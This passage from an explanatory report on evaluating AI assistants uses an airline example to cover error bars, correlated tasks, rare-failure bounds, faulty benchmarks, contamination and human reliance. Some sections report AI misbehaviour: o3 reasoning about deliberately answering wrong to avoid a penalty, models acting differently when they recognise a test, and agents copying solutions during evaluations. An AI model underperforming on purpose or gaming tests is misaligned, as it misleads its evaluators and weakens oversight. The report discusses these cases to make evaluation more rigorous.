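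The 80% can be an estimate of benchmark accuracy or of generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact tasks in the benchmark, here the 200 messages. Generalised accuracy is the expected performance on the wider population that those tasks represent, here everything that passengers send. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) defines the two separately because each needs its own calculation of uncertainty.

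A buyer nearly always needs generalised accuracy, because its customers will send messages that weren't in the test. The same is true of a regulator deciding whether a system is fit for public use. Benchmark accuracy is enough for narrower questions, such as whether an update made the assistant worse on the same 200 messages, or whether it passes a fixed list of cases that every system must handle.

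Results vary for two reasons. Some messages are harder than others, so the assistant's success rate differs from message to message. Suppose the variance of those rates is 0.06. The assistant may also succeed on one run and fail on the next with the same message, and the average variance of this kind is 0.10. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, combines them differently for the two measures:

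- Benchmark accuracy: √(0.10 ÷ 1,000 runs) = 0.01, or 1 point
- Generalised accuracy: √(0.06 ÷ 200 tasks + 0.10 ÷ 1,000 runs) = 0.02, or 2 points

The first formula leaves out the differences between messages because the messages are fixed. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 78% to 82% for benchmark accuracy and from 76% to 84% for generalised accuracy.

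The airline can calculate the 2 points without knowing either variance. It averages the five runs of each message, takes the standard deviation of the 200 averages and divides it by √200, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. A common mistake is to treat the 1,000 runs as 1,000 separate tasks, which gives √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or 1.3 points, and is wrong for both measures. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives this pooled formula for confidence intervals, although it also contains the correct one for generalised accuracy.

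The correct formula shows why more runs can't replace more tasks:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

Running the 200 messages ten times as often reduces the standard error of generalised accuracy by only 0.2 points. Even unlimited runs would leave it at 1.7 points (√(0.06 ÷ 200)), because the test would still cover only 200 messages. With the same 1,000 runs, the airline would get the smallest standard error by running 1,000 different messages once each, but it couldn't then tell whether the assistant is consistent. Running 200 messages five times each is a reasonable compromise.

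Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature to reduce the noise unless the model will be used at that temperature. For example, a model that answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may, at a lower temperature, always get the first right and always get the second wrong. This removes the variation between runs but increases the variation between questions, which extra runs can't reduce.

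The formulas above assume a simple random sample of messages. For a stratified sample, the airline calculates the variance for each type of message, multiplies it by the square of that type's share of traffic and adds the results. The traffic-weighted score of 89% from the earlier mailbox test of 100 messages has a standard error of 3.4 points, so the true score could plausibly be from 82% to 96%.

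### Tasks that share a source

Suppose that the airline found only 20 suitable messages and had a language model write ten variations of each. An assistant that fails on one variation will probably fail on the others, so the 200 messages contain less information than 200 unrelated ones. Their equivalent in unrelated messages is roughly:

number of tasks ÷ (1 + (tasks per source − 1) × correlation within a source)

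Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this correlation at about 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. At that value, the airline's 200 messages would give only as much information as 26 independent ones. When Qiu measured the effect directly, scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points if every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points if they came from only ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value just 51% of the time.

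Tasks can share a source without being very similar. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 coding tasks from 12 software projects, and differences between projects typically accounted for only 3.4% of the variance in results. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave a result only about as precise as 26 tasks chosen at random.

The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation between related tasks. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one. This method works poorly when the tasks come from only a few sources, because the test then contains little evidence of how much sources differ. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from other tasks or earlier systems' results. Intervals widened using this estimate contained the right value 93% to 98% of the time.

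### What NIST's mixed models estimate

Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages). They analysed the results with generalised linear mixed models, a technique that is well established in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, p is the probability that an AI model answers a question correctly:

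log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = the AI model's ability − the question's difficulty

Fitting this statistical model to all the results at once estimates each AI model's ability, each question's difficulty, and how much performance varies between questions and between runs. It also estimates generalised accuracy, often with a narrower interval than an average would give. According to NIST's summary of the report, two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models.

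The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses a model of this kind to compare AI systems' answers about 200 research papers, and assumes that the papers' effects follow a normal distribution. The effects of the airline's messages might not, since most messages are easy and a separate group, those about bookings with a second airline, is very hard. The simple version above also assumes that each question is equally hard for every AI model, which would be false if only one of the two suppliers had trained its assistant on Portuguese. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

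According to *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, an independent summary, Keller and colleagues consider the method most suitable when a benchmark is fairly small and many AI models have been tested on it. The method would probably be less useful to an airline comparing two candidate models than to a public leaderboard.

Separating the two kinds of variation can also reveal differences that an average hides. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard task sets, "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about simple tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are valid). Compared with Formal Fallacies, results on Penguins varied less on any one question but more from one question to another, so failures were more predictable. Extra runs would therefore make the score more precise on Formal Fallacies than they would on Penguins.

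### Comparing suppliers

When two assistants answer the same messages, the airline should calculate the difference between their scores on each message, and then the standard error of the mean difference. Some of the luck in the choice of messages affects both assistants equally and cancels out. Suppose a second assistant has the same variances as the first, and their success rates on individual messages have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference is then 2.2 points if both answer the same 200 messages, compared with 2.8 points if each answers a separate set of 200.

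A test of this size is still too imprecise to reliably distinguish systems with similar scores. Under Miller's sample-size formula, a difference must be at least 6.3 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The same chance of detecting a 3-point difference would require about 870 messages.

Choosing the top scorer introduces a further error, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. If five assistants all had a true success rate of 80%, with independent standard errors of 2 points, the best score would average about 82.3%. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect on public leaderboards, including SWE-bench Verified, where it puts the leaders' score of 79.2% about 0.9 points too high. It also finds that 13 of the 173 entries there form a top tier that the data can't rank. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025,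 and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The airline can avoid the problem by testing the winning supplier again on new messages and reporting only the second score.

### Showing that a failure is rare

The usual formula for a standard error is unreliable when failures are rare. If the assistant handles all 20 fraudulent claims in a test correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if it were certain that no fraudulent claim would ever succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that intervals based on this formula are usually too narrow with fewer than a few hundred tasks. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here puts the success rate between 84% and 100%.

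A test without failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 independent runs without a failure would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The airline can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of runs, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 runs without a failure. Drug regulators use the same "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial has had.

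Suppose 3,000 of the airline's 10,000 monthly conversations involve a refund. A failure rate of 1% would mean 30 wrong payments a month, or €4,500 at €150 each, and a test of 300 refunds with no failures can't rule out a rate just below that. Testing 3,000 refunds is practical because a program can check each payment against the booking record. To show that the rate is below 1%, the airline would need about 470 runs if one failed and 630 if two failed. *CORE-RL* (2026) suggests adding runs in stages, and only while the system still has a realistic chance of passing. The airline would have to fix the stages and the pass mark in advance, since stopping as soon as the result looks good would pass too many bad assistants.

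The runs also have to be independent. If the assistant always fails on the same 1% of messages, a sample of 60 messages has a 55% chance of containing none of them, and running each message five times doesn't change that. So the 3,000 refunds have to be different cases, not 600 cases run five times each.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, adds that anyone who reads "no events" should ask how thoroughly the study looked for them. If the airline's grader catches only 70% of bad replies, 300 replies with no detected failures support a limit of about 1.4%, not 1%.

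Such evidence is much more expensive for open-ended work. If an expert needs two hours to grade the assistant's handling of a complicated case, 300 cases take 600 hours and 3,000 cases take more than three years of full-time work. Running the tasks can also be expensive. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single task in some agent benchmarks uses hundreds of dollars' worth of computing. An airline that can afford only 30 expert-graded cases could see no failures even if the assistant's true failure rate were almost 10%, so it should keep staff approval for cases that only an expert can judge.

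Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a clean result barely helps to distinguish between systems that very rarely fail. A system that fails on 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of passing a 520-prompt test without a failure, and one that fails half as often has a 77% chance. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, argues for tests that better separate safe systems from unsafe ones, rather than larger tests. If a skilled attacker could fool 90% of unsafe assistants but only 10% of safe ones, one failed attack would be as strong evidence of safety as thousands of ordinary prompts without a failure. Those percentages are illustrative, and the airline would have to establish them for its own attackers before relying on the argument.

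### Reporting a profile

A single average would discard most of this information. The airline's report should instead give a result for each requirement, with its uncertainty and the limit that the airline set before the test. For example:

| Requirement | Result | What the data support at 95% confidence | Limit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong refunds | 0 in 3,000 cases | Below 0.1% | 0.1% | Met |
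| No leaks of personal data | 2 in 400 cases | Below 1.6% | 1% | Not shown |
| Messages handled correctly | 80% | 76% to 84% | At least 75% | Met |
| Equal success in English and Portuguese | Portuguese 10 points lower | 0 to 20 points lower | At most 5 points lower | Not shown |

In the second row, the observed leak rate is 0.5%, half the limit, but the airline can't yet rule out a rate above 1%. Luettgau and colleagues criticise safety thresholds that rely on a single figure, because results of 24.9% and 25.1% may be indistinguishable yet fall on opposite sides of the threshold. For a severe failure, the assistant should pass only if the whole interval is below the limit.

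The last row shows why each user group needs its own sample. If 40 of the 200 messages are in Portuguese and the rest are in English, success rates of 72% in Portuguese and 82% in English average to 80%, but 40 messages are too few to measure the gap well. Mixed models can make estimates for small groups more stable by using information from larger ones. But they also pull the small group's result towards the rest, which could hide the disparity the airline is looking for, so a report should also show the unadjusted figures.

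#### How weights change the ranking

The ranking of two suppliers can depend on how much each requirement counts. Suppose one assistant scores 95% on refunds and 80% on complete replies, while another scores 88% and 90%. With equal weights, the second wins by 89.0 to 87.5. If refunds count for 70%, the first wins by 90.5 to 88.6. The order changes when the weight on refunds passes 59%, and publishing that figure would give buyers more information than publishing either total.

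On real benchmarks, changing the scoring formula or the set of tasks can change the ranking, mostly between systems with similar scores. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), the published formula puts DeepSeek-V3.2 first, but ranking by one of its components alone would put Gemma-3-27B first. *NFTBench* (2026) recalculates its ranking 41 times, leaving out one group of related tasks each time, and leaving out one of these groups moves Opus 5.5 ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. By contrast, the ranking in *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking work, stays fairly stable under several sets of weights. Benchmark designers should run such checks and publish the results, so that buyers know which places in the ranking they can rely on.

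#### Data, settings and the limits of the claim

Readers can redo these calculations only if they have the result of every run on every task. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing evaluations, is built around a table of results for each item rather than a pair of averages. A buyer with this table can apply its own weights, compare two assistants message by message and allow for related tasks. The data also help people plan later tests. Qiu used the public results of ten earlier systems on SWE-bench Verified to predict how much a typical new system's score would vary if its 40 tasks came from only a few software projects. The predictions were within 3% for tests that covered two or more projects. The airline can publish results by task number and message type while keeping the messages private.

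The report should also state the model version, instructions, tools, temperature, number of runs, grader and rules for excluding failed runs. Kaur notes that even a measured harm rate depends on the testing procedure, the scoring rule and the choice of prompts as well as on the model.

The final claim should cover only what the airline tested. A defensible claim would be "In November 2026, this version of the assistant, with these instructions and tools, handled an estimated 80% of messages correctly (95% interval 76% to 84%). The messages were a random sample of last year's English and Portuguese mail." The claim "Our assistant is 80% reliable" would be too broad. If the test included no attacks by skilled fraudsters and no days when the booking system was down, the statement should say so.

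## Keeping the benchmark sound over time

If an airline tests its assistant this year and a new version next year, it will want to compare the two scores. By then, some of the tasks may have proved faulty, a supplier may have trained its model on others, and the refund policy may have changed. Any of these can change the score even if the assistant is no better or worse.

### Faulty tasks and answer keys

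The airline part of τ-bench is the public benchmark closest to what the airline needs, but *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks. According to Princeton HAL, some tasks had wrong answer keys, contradicted the policy or described the request ambiguously. Others referred to past dates, which made the requested action impossible.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found 25 faulty tasks in a separate audit. They started with tasks on which fewer than 5% of runs succeeded and tasks on which better agents failed relatively more often. They then used automated judges to review the run logs, and people checked each task. When the faulty tasks were removed, the average pass^5 (the share of tasks an agent completed in all five runs) across 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies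 an average pass^5 of under 2% on the faulty tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues compared reliability scores with and without the 24 tasks. Removing them raised accuracy and, for almost every agent, predictability and safety. Calibration improved most, but consistency and robustness didn't improve reliably.

For example, suppose an agent is 90% confident on every task and succeeds on 90% of runs of the 26 sound tasks, but is marked as failing every run of the other 24 because their answer keys are wrong. Its measured success rate is 47%, so it looks badly overconfident, with a calibration score of 0.57. Removing the faulty tasks raises that score to 1.00 but lowers outcome consistency from 0.81 to 0.64, because failing a task every time counts as perfectly consistent.

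Reviewing failed tasks mostly uncovers faults that lower scores. To find scoring rules that pass bad work, developers can run an agent that makes no real attempt at the tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an agent that does nothing and scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. When a passenger asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, so the scorer counts doing nothing as a correct refusal. An agent that outputs all the data scores 40%. Both beat the 20.8% average of the 13 real agents.

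The guidance has two main checks and also covers how developers should report a benchmark's limitations. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means the score correctly indicates whether the agent completed the task. The airline could apply both checks by running a silent assistant, an assistant that refunds everybody, and a set of replies by experienced staff. The first two should score badly and the third well.

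Strong models can also help find wrong answer keys. Yue and Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, and examined 69 disputed questions. The answer key was wrong on 63 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). That is only about 1% of the questions tested, but enough to matter when the best models are one percentage point apart.

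### Contamination and the withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers filter an older set of tasks. In February 2026, the company stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

The first was faulty tests. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. One test required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned. A model that solved every task except the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

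The second reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that wasn't in the task description, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, to see what they could recall. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when given only the task's ID. This is strong evidence that the models' training data included some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

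OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while a panel of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. If so, a model that scores 80.3% must have earned at least 10 percentage points on broken tasks. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or benefited from tests that accept incomplete work.

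Agents can also find answers during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The airline's test could easily have the same flaw, because booking records copied from last year may show the refund that staff eventually paid. The airline has to restore each record to its state when the passenger wrote, and check the logs for signs that an agent looked up the answer.

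### Tuning, selective reporting and saturation

A developer can tune its system to a benchmark without ever seeing the tasks. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AILuminate, a safety benchmark that uses an automated grader. A developer with a copy of the grader could build it into its product and block every reply the grader would fail. The product would get a perfect safety score, even if some of the grader's judgements were wrong. A score that rises on the benchmark but not on new tasks or with a different grader is a sign of tuning. Keeping the grader private and limiting the number of attempts make tuning harder.

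Limiting attempts also reduces selective reporting. Given the standard errors in the earlier example of five equal assistants, a supplier that reported only the best of 20 equal versions would overstate its success rate by 3.7 points on average. A buyer may notice only that the supplier switches benchmarks from one model to the next. The airline can prevent this by running the tests itself and publishing every result, including those of suppliers that withdraw afterwards.

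*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a rule for public leaderboards, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score too high for it to separate them. Developers usually respond with harder tasks, but *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) attributes much of the problem to pass/fail scoring. Hu rescored released runs of eight agent benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, contest scores separate the top ten systems, but all ten tie when scored only on whether they beat the median human. In a rerun of another benchmark, models with the same pass rate differed more than tenfold on a quantity that the tests did not measure. Hu recommends graded scores,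 measured against dated reference results.

Saturation is less of a problem when a benchmark tests reliability than when it ranks systems. If both suppliers' assistants pass 3,000 refund cases without an error, the airline can't use the test to decide which is better, but the test has shown that both meet the limit. The airline should keep the test to catch later versions that perform worse, and choose between the suppliers on other requirements.

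### Drift and test recognition

A benchmark can also go out of date while its tasks stay the same. The refund policy changes, passengers start to ask about a new type of fare, or the company behind the automated grader replaces the model. To find out what has changed, the airline can keep a set of stored replies that experts have graded, and an old assistant built on a model that the airline runs itself and never updates. If the grader starts to score the stored replies differently, the grader has drifted. If those scores are stable but the old assistant's results change by more than chance would explain, the cause is probably in the tasks or the booking system. The airline also needs recent messages to find out whether passengers have begun to ask new questions, because the old assistant's results won't show this.

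Some systems behave differently when they recognise a test. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for scoring very well on physics questions and should therefore deliberately answer incorrectly. In another case, it considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so the problem was visible in the record of its reasoning but not in its score. Such records are useful but incomplete, because a model may not write down everything that influences its answer.

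The airline would worry more about an assistant that is unusually careful during tests. The airline should remove obvious signs of a test, such as passengers called "Test User" and sequential booking codes. It can also send requests from invented passengers through the live channel and check whether the assistant handles them as it did in the test.

### How BenchRisk scores benchmarks

McGregor and colleagues developed BenchRisk, a method that rates benchmarks by how well they guard against such problems. They read the documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 failure modes (ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision) and 196 mitigations. They grouped the failure modes under five headings: longevity, correctness, comprehensiveness, consistency of scores, and intelligibility.

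Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1, and its likelihood starts at 1, the worst case. A mitigation reduces the severity, the likelihood or both by a set proportion. The risk is severity times likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for the risk it removes. For example, unlimited attempts by developers have a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts attempts, which cuts the likelihood by 70%. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, and the benchmark earns 0.56 points. A second mitigation that halved the remaining likelihood would reduce the risk to 0.12. BenchRisk adds up the points under each heading and converts them to a scale from 0 to 100.

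Every benchmark had significant weaknesses under at least one heading, and longevity was the worst. AILuminate scored 75 for longevity and ARC-AGI-Private, a set of secret puzzles, scored 52. None of the other 24 scored above 28, and half of all the benchmarks scored 5 or less. McGregor and colleagues attribute this mostly to the aims of academic researchers, who publish their data so that others can repeat the work. Scope was another common weakness. Sixteen benchmarks had no measures to reduce the risk that their task was defined too broadly for them to cover.

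These scores are a useful checklist but a weak measurement. The severities and reductions are expert estimates. When five of the researchers separately scored the bias benchmark BBQ, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.53. Some of the researchers also helped create AILuminate, which ranked first. A high score means that a benchmark has protections, but it doesn't show that the answer keys are right. Benchmark owners will be able to score their own benchmarks without providing evidence.

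### Comparing the remedies

Four remedies address contamination and tuning, and each leaves a different problem unsolved:

| Remedy | What it helps to prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Training on the questions and answers | Outsiders can't spot faulty tasks |
| Regular replacement | Gradual leaks and outdated tasks | The new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones |
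| Generated variants | Memorising exact wording, names and amounts | Variants of one message share its faults and add little new information |
| Blind testing by a third party | Repeated attempts and selective publication | The third party may not have tasks that resemble the buyer's |

Generated variants also help test reliability. Rabanser and colleagues recommend building changes like those in their robustness tests into the benchmark itself. A program could also set every travel date relative to the day of the test, which would prevent τ-bench's problem with past dates.

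NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), which began in July 2026, uses blind testing. An organisation with suitable data gives NIST a dataset and a task that nobody else can access, and NIST runs developers' models on them in a closed environment. Data providers learn how leading models perform on their own work without organising a test themselves.

The programme is still very small. According to NIST (2026), it started with results from a single model on three tests, covering quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. It aims for hundreds of tests. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that results on these tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones. An airline could offer its messages as a dataset, but a test of submitted models would not cover the airline's own instructions, search tool and booking system. To test those as well, the airline would need the same arrangement for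 whole applications.

Blind testing is also less secret when the model runs on its supplier's servers, because the supplier receives every test message. The airline can forbid the supplier from storing the messages or training on them, but it can't easily check whether the supplier complies.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Keeping tasks private stops developers from seeing them but also makes mistakes harder to find. FrontierMath is a mostly private set of difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, its owner, Epoch AI, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 the following month, together 42% of the set. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. This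 is a poor compromise, because OpenAI can see tasks that its competitors can't, and the public can't check them.

Publishing the tasks lets outsiders find faults, as they did with τ-bench, but somebody still has to fix them. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* audited all of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks and judged 15% to 24% of them unsolvable. The benchmark's maintainers did not reply to a report of the problem, and OpenAI was still recommending the benchmark at the time. τ-bench's maintainers issued corrected tasks in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*, but the old version remains available, so readers have to check which version a score refers to.

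An independent auditor can provide much of the scrutiny without publishing the tasks. By the rule of three, if the auditor finds no faults in 60 randomly chosen tasks, fewer than about 5% of all the tasks are probably faulty. Kirgis and colleagues propose similar restricted access to the logs of agents' runs. The airline can also publish tasks once it has stopped using them, so that outsiders can eventually check them. For a test that decides whether an assistant may pay refunds, this combination is better than permanent secrecy or full publication.

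### Rankings and absolute thresholds

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts most criticisms of benchmarks but argues that they drove progress because they ranked models correctly. The main evidence comes from image recognition, where models that did better on ImageNet, the leading benchmark of the 2010s, also did better on many other datasets. Researchers also built "ImageNot", a noisy dataset designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, however, did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

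Hardt thinks that this stability is weaker for language models. They train on unknown parts of the internet, so a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a weak model can also change the order of the leaders. Rankings near the top may also mean little. Hu found that neighbouring systems in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in its tests.

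Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show whether an assistant is good enough for the airline. Suppose two assistants handle 97% and 94% of real messages correctly, but score 99.5% and 99% on a benchmark that is too easy. The benchmark ranks them correctly, but both would wrongly pass a 98% requirement. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes a compass, which has to get the order right, from a certificate, which has to get the level right. Each needs its own evidence. Hardt's remedy of extra training doesn't help with the level either, because it shows how good a model could become, and the airline will use the assistant as it is.

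A ranking can provide indirect evidence that a system meets a threshold if it includes another system whose performance in use is already known. If the current assistant meets the airline's limit with real passengers, and a new one clearly beats it on every relevant requirement, the new one probably meets the limit too. This works only if the benchmark ranks the assistants in the same order as their performance in real use. Comparing two similar assistants is therefore safer than comparing an assistant with a human employee, since benchmarks are especially misleading when they compare people with machines, as Hardt acknowledges. For a severe failure, the airline still needs to measure the rate directly on a fresh sample.

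### A renewal plan for the airline

The airline needs some tasks that stay the same, so that it can compare versions, and some that no supplier has seen. One workable plan is:

| Part of the test | Contents | Renewal | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Specification, types of message and limits | When the policy or the law changes | Everyone |
| Fixed set | 100 private messages | Replaced after two years | Test team and auditor |
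| Fresh set | 200 messages drawn at random from the past year's mail | Replaced every six months | Test team and auditor until retired |
| Practice set | Retired messages with model answers | Grows as tasks retire | Everyone, after removal of personal data |
| Reference material | The frozen assistant and 200 expert-graded replies | Kept as long as possible | Test team and auditor |

Each supplier gets one attempt per version of its assistant. The supplier receives a score for each requirement and type of message, but not the test messages, answer keys or grading prompt. The fixed set of test messages needs an end date because suppliers' servers process the messages at every test and could record them.

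The airline bases its decision on the fresh-set score, and comparing it with the fixed-set score can reveal contamination or tuning. Suppose a supplier's new version scores 90% on the fixed set and 80% on the fresh one. The frozen assistant scores 75% on both, so the fresh messages are probably not harder. If results vary as much as in the earlier example of 200 messages with five runs each, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 3.9 points and a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 18, whereas a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. With a 10-point gap, the airline should ask the supplier for an explanation and retire the fixed set early.

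When the refund policy changes, the fresh set uses the new policy. Each message in the fixed set keeps the policy that applied when the airline wrote the task. The assistant receives that policy with its instructions, so its old and new versions are tested on the same problem. If a message can't be separated from an outdated rule, the airline drops it from both scores.

Faulty tasks need a similar procedure. The test team corrects or removes the task, rescores every supplier's stored replies, and publishes the old and new results with version numbers. If the correction changes what the assistant sees, every supplier has to run the task again. The team should also review a random sample of tasks that the suppliers passed. If it corrected only the tasks that suppliers complained about, scores would drift upwards, especially for the supplier that complained most.

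## Checking scores against use by real people

A benchmark score measures what the airline's assistant writes or pays, but what happens to a passenger also depends on what she tells the assistant and what she does with its reply. She may forget to mention that her booking includes a second airline, which changes what she is owed. She may read "you can claim a hotel room" as "we have booked you a hotel room". She could then spend the night in the terminal even if the reply earned full marks for the message the assistant received.

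People also rely on AI too much or too little. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect output or delegating a decision inappropriately. For example, lawyers submitted a court brief that cited six cases a language model had invented. Under-reliance includes ignoring correct advice because the system was wrong before.

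Asking users whether they trust a system doesn't reveal either problem, because it measures their attitude rather than how they rely on the system. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), physicians' ratings of medical answers differed clearly between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while laypeople rated all three favourably. The evidence is weak because the study had only five physicians and ten laypeople, but it suggests that passengers' star ratings might not distinguish a good assistant from one that only sounds plausible.

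### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers usually measure it by having a person make a decision, showing them the AI's advice, and letting them decide again. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and 20 of them used this procedure.

Suppose an airline employee decides whether to pay or refuse 100 refund claims in this way:

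| Employee's first decision | Assistant's advice | Claims | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |

The simplest measures are the share of wrong advice the employee accepts (10 of 16, or 63%) and the share of right advice they reject (5 of 84, or 6%). However, in six of the ten cases where the employee accepted wrong advice, they had already made the same mistake without help.

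Two newer measures avoid this problem by counting only claims on which the employee and the assistant first disagreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas that amount to:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer (15 ÷ 20 = 0.75)
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer (6 ÷ 10 = 0.60)

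An employee who always follows the assistant scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. Only someone who can tell good advice from bad scores highly on both.

The airline should also compare how the employee and the assistant perform together with how each performs alone. Out of 100 claims, the employee alone gets 74 right, the assistant alone gets 84, and together they get 85. They would get 94 if the employee always knew when to accept the assistant's answer. The employee's review therefore yields one more correct decision per 100 claims than the assistant alone, and the airline has to decide whether that is worth the employee's time.

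Such experiments may not reflect ordinary work. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants were novices, and seven studies only simulated the AI. Employees also rarely write down their own decision before looking at the advice. Raees and Papangelis list techniques that force people to think before accepting advice among those that improved reliance, so having staff record a decision first may make them look more careful than they usually are.

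The measures fit conversations with passengers less well, because a passenger usually has no first decision to record and may follow only part of a reply. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking at outcomes instead, counting reliance on the system as appropriate if the user reaches her goal and as over-reliance if she doesn't. But this definition counts bad luck as poor judgement. If fog delays a flight that the assistant correctly recommended, the passenger who took it could be counted as over-relying on the assistant, even though she didn't. Outcomes are therefore more informative when averaged over many passengers than when used to judge one.

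### How a better assistant can lead to worse decisions

Suppose staff must approve every refund decision the assistant proposes. The old assistant is right on 80% of claims. Staff know it makes mistakes, so they check every proposal and catch 80% of the errors. The new assistant is right on 92% of claims. After weeks of correct proposals, staff check only one in four and approve the rest unread. They still catch 80% of the errors in the proposals they check, and they never overturn a correct one.

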